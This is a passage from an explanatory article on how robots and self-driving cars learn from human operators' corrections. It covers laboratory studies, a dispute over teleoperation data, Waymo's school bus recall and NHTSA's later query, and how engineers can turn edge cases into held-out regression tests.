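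They also tested whether it matters that the policy improves during the session. For comparison, they left the starting policy unchanged while collecting corrections and trained it afterwards. The final policies were about equally good. The continuously updated one completed one or two more runs out of 20 on three of the four tasks and the same number on the other. A company that retrains its robots overnight would apparently get policies almost as good, though it would wait longer for them.

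Both studies trained and tested each policy on the same task. Gu and colleagues started every test from a predefined set of positions and didn't check whether the robot kept its new skills over the long term. The results make it plausible that a robot with a fixed job in a fixed place will soon need much less help, but they are weak evidence about a home robot, which has to work in a different kitchen in every house.

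### The dispute over operators' recordings

In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (Rudin, 2026), Nikita Rudin argues that the industry is paying for the wrong data. He says that operators can't feel what the robot touches or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot learns to do the same. He adds that teleoperation datasets are more than 100,000 times smaller than those used for language models, and that every moved shelf or unfamiliar door handle requires a new demonstration.

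Rudin runs Flexion, which recently raised $50 million and trains humanoid robots mainly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where a robot can fail millions of times without breaking anything. His article promotes this method over those of his competitors.

Independent evidence supports Rudin's complaint about quality. XPENG's humanoid robot learned to hesitate from its operators, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that a person's corrective action was often no better than the robot's own. His complaint about quantity is more convincing for demonstrations than for corrections. An operator who demonstrates whole tasks spends most of the time on things the robot can already do, whereas the operator in the screwdriver experiment needed less than a minute of control. Rudin also exaggerates in saying that every variation needs a new demonstration, since a policy that has learned to open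 one door handle may well manage a similar one.

Wang and colleagues object that skills learned in simulation often transfer badly to the real world when a task involves contact and precision, such as inserting a connector. Their employer has invested in the rival approach. The two camps' methods also overlap, since Rudin's own article describes a Flexion robot as trained partly with teleoperation.

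Other developers record people directly. A worker might wear a camera while tidying a room, or do the task with a hand-held gripper that resembles the robot's. She can move at a natural speed and, with the gripper, feel the object's resistance. Rudin accepts that this produces more natural movements, but objects that it still requires a constant supply of human labour. According to him, start-ups in China, India, Europe and the United States now sell demonstration data, and these companies benefit if developers believe they need more of it.

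Such recordings can give a policy a broad foundation before it starts work, but like ordinary demonstrations, they contain few of the robot's own mistakes. Corrections can add examples of those mistakes, and Børnich combines recordings and corrections in roughly this way.

Rudin's best point is that developers who call teleoperation a bridge to autonomy should have data showing that they are relying less on people. The two laboratory studies provide some such data for a handful of tasks. Waymo says its cars now send fewer requests per mile, but it gave no figures, so its claim doesn't meet that standard.

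### Failures that nobody corrects

A robot's failure goes uncorrected if no one notices it. For example, a car might drive past a stopped school bus because its software wrongly concluded that it should move on. The car doesn't request help, so no operator sees the scene, and the log looks like a normal trip. If engineers train on such logs as examples of good driving, they may reinforce the mistake.

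Someone outside the system may notice the mistake instead. NHTSA opened its first investigation into the problem because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school bus in the January 2026 incident in Austin had cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arms. NHTSA concluded from the distance Waymo's cars covered each week that similar incidents had probably happened before, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

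Companies can also search their own records for failures. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's monitoring found the incident, although nobody had issued a ticket. To get corrections for undetected failures, a company therefore needs people or software to review trips that seemed to go well, in addition to those where an operator helped.

The opposite problem arises when a company keeps only successful runs. The screwdriver robot's system discarded failed runs, including those in which the operator had tried to help. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the data. The operator, too, is most likely to fail in the hardest situations, so this rule could remove the cases the policy most needs to learn.

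### Why the remaining requests get harder

Some problems are too rare to produce many corrections. Suppose 1,000 home robots each do five tasks a day, and a certain kind of drawer jam occurs once in 100,000 tasks. The jam would occur about every 20 days across the fleet, so collecting 50 corrections would take nearly three years. Engineers could jam a drawer on purpose and collect the corrections in an afternoon, but only if they already know about the problem.

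Common, simple problems disappear first because they produce the most data. In an invented example, a robot fleet sends operators 900 easy requests a week that take one minute each and 100 hard ones that take ten minutes each. Training then removes 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 900 | 90 |
| Hard requests | 100 | 90 |
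| Operators' time | 1,900 minutes | 990 minutes |
| Average time per request | 1.9 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The company could announce that requests had fallen by 82%, but its operators' work has fallen by only 48%. Half of the remaining requests are difficult, and the operators have fewer easy ones to practise on. Something similar may explain why the sandwich robot's need for intervention fell more slowly than its failures, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

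The way operators correct the robot may also have to change as it improves. AgiBot's system could rewind the robot by up to three seconds, letting the operator correct it from a point before the mistake. Wang and colleagues compared rewinding with direct takeover on the sandwich task. When the initial policy had a 20% success rate, direct takeover led to a score of 0.69 and rewinding to 0.50. When it had an 80% success rate, direct takeover led to 0.84 and rewinding to 0.91. They suggest that a weak policy first needs to learn how to recover from mistakes, while a good one benefits more from learning to get the movement right the first time.

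Rewinding has a limit outside the laboratory, because a robot can move its arm back to where it was but can't undo some effects of its actions, such as spilling milk.

### Waymo's school bus fix

An update can also create a new problem. Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from blocking buses. According to the December 2025 recall report on NHTSA's website, these features didn't cause the school bus violations until Waymo released new software that August. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and some cars then wrongly determined that they were blocking a stopped school bus and should drive on.

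Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. Their fix made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The report says that "successful validation" came first but doesn't describe the tests.

In December, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The August release may not explain all the earlier violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported six in Atlanta "since May", and if the first was in May, the August release could not have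 caused it.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. The agency wants to know whether the software fix was adequate and to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports", as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

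The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo had fixed every car, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the following year, the monthly rate would have dropped from five to little more than one. Waymo's fleet also grew in that time, so the rate per car would have dropped further. Still, 15 incidents would be far too many for a problem the company had described as fixed.

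Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* adds that the company will answer the agency's questions and favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. If the violations have stopped, later updates may have succeeded where the November one fell short. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it, so some violations may not have led to citations.

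A recall query doesn't establish that the fix failed, or that data from remote operators caused the problem or failed to fix it. The recall report describes a change in the car's priorities and doesn't mention training on operators' answers. At least one later violation, on 12 January 2026, followed an operator's mistaken answer about the bus's signals, which is a different problem from the one Waymo set out to fix.

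Waymo has also had to return to the problem of how its cars behave around construction zones. After reviewing that behavior, it decided on a recall in June 2026, began updating the cars on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, according to a recall report published by NHTSA (2026). After California's freeway ban in November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, and the remedy is still unfinished. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* doesn't date the construction-zone incidents behind the ban, so some of them may have happened before the June update.

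### Turning an edge case into a test

After engineers fix an edge case, they need to check that it stays fixed. For the school bus fault, they could start by rebuilding one incident in a simulator, using the car's log and, if the school district shares it, video from the bus. Then they should run the old software in it. If the simulated car doesn't drive past the bus, the reconstruction is missing whatever caused the fault, and a new version could pass the test without fixing it.

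Next, they vary the scene by combining five bus positions, four road layouts, three kinds of lighting and five traffic patterns, for 300 versions in all. In some, other drivers pass the bus illegally, as happened in Austin. In others, a car waits close behind the Waymo, or a child crosses late.

The engineers must keep some of these scenes out of training to test whether the software has learned to stop for school buses in general or only in the scenes it trained on. Holding back one whole traffic pattern (60 scenes) would be better than picking 60 scenes at random, because each randomly picked scene would have near-copies among the 240 used for training. If the software passes all 60, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate in such scenes below about 5%. That estimate is optimistic, because the rule assumes independent encounters and these scenes are variants of one incident.

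The test also needs scenes in which the car should move, such as a city bus trying to pull out or a school bus parked with its lights off. Without them, a car that never moved near a bus would get full marks, even though it would block the road.

Engineers should rerun the test after every update, even one that seems unrelated to school buses. The fault in Waymo's August release came from a change to the software's predictions about other road users. A test with stopped school buses might have caught it before the release reached the streets, if the test included the positions in which the software classified the car as being in the way.

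A held-out scene is a fair test only until engineers use it to improve the software. If the car fails and they study the recording to find out why, the scene effectively becomes training data, and they need a new one. Real incidents are one source of new scenes. On 6 November 2026, Waymo finished an update prompted by a collision in which one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Engineers could create new test scenes from this incident by varying how long the officer is hidden and whether the signal changes in the meantime.

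Developers of home robots can do much of this with real objects. They could put a mug in positions where no operator has ever corrected the robot, and test those positions again after each update. Software agents are even easier to test, because engineers can save a copy of a web page where the agent failed and change its layout, prices or wording.

Each test should also record whether the agent asked for help. A new version that passes all 60 school bus scenes by calling an operator every time may be safe, but its help rate hasn't improved. Engineers could run the scenes once with correct answers from a simulated operator, once with wrong answers to see whether the agent still stays behind the bus, and once with no answers to see how much it can now do alone.
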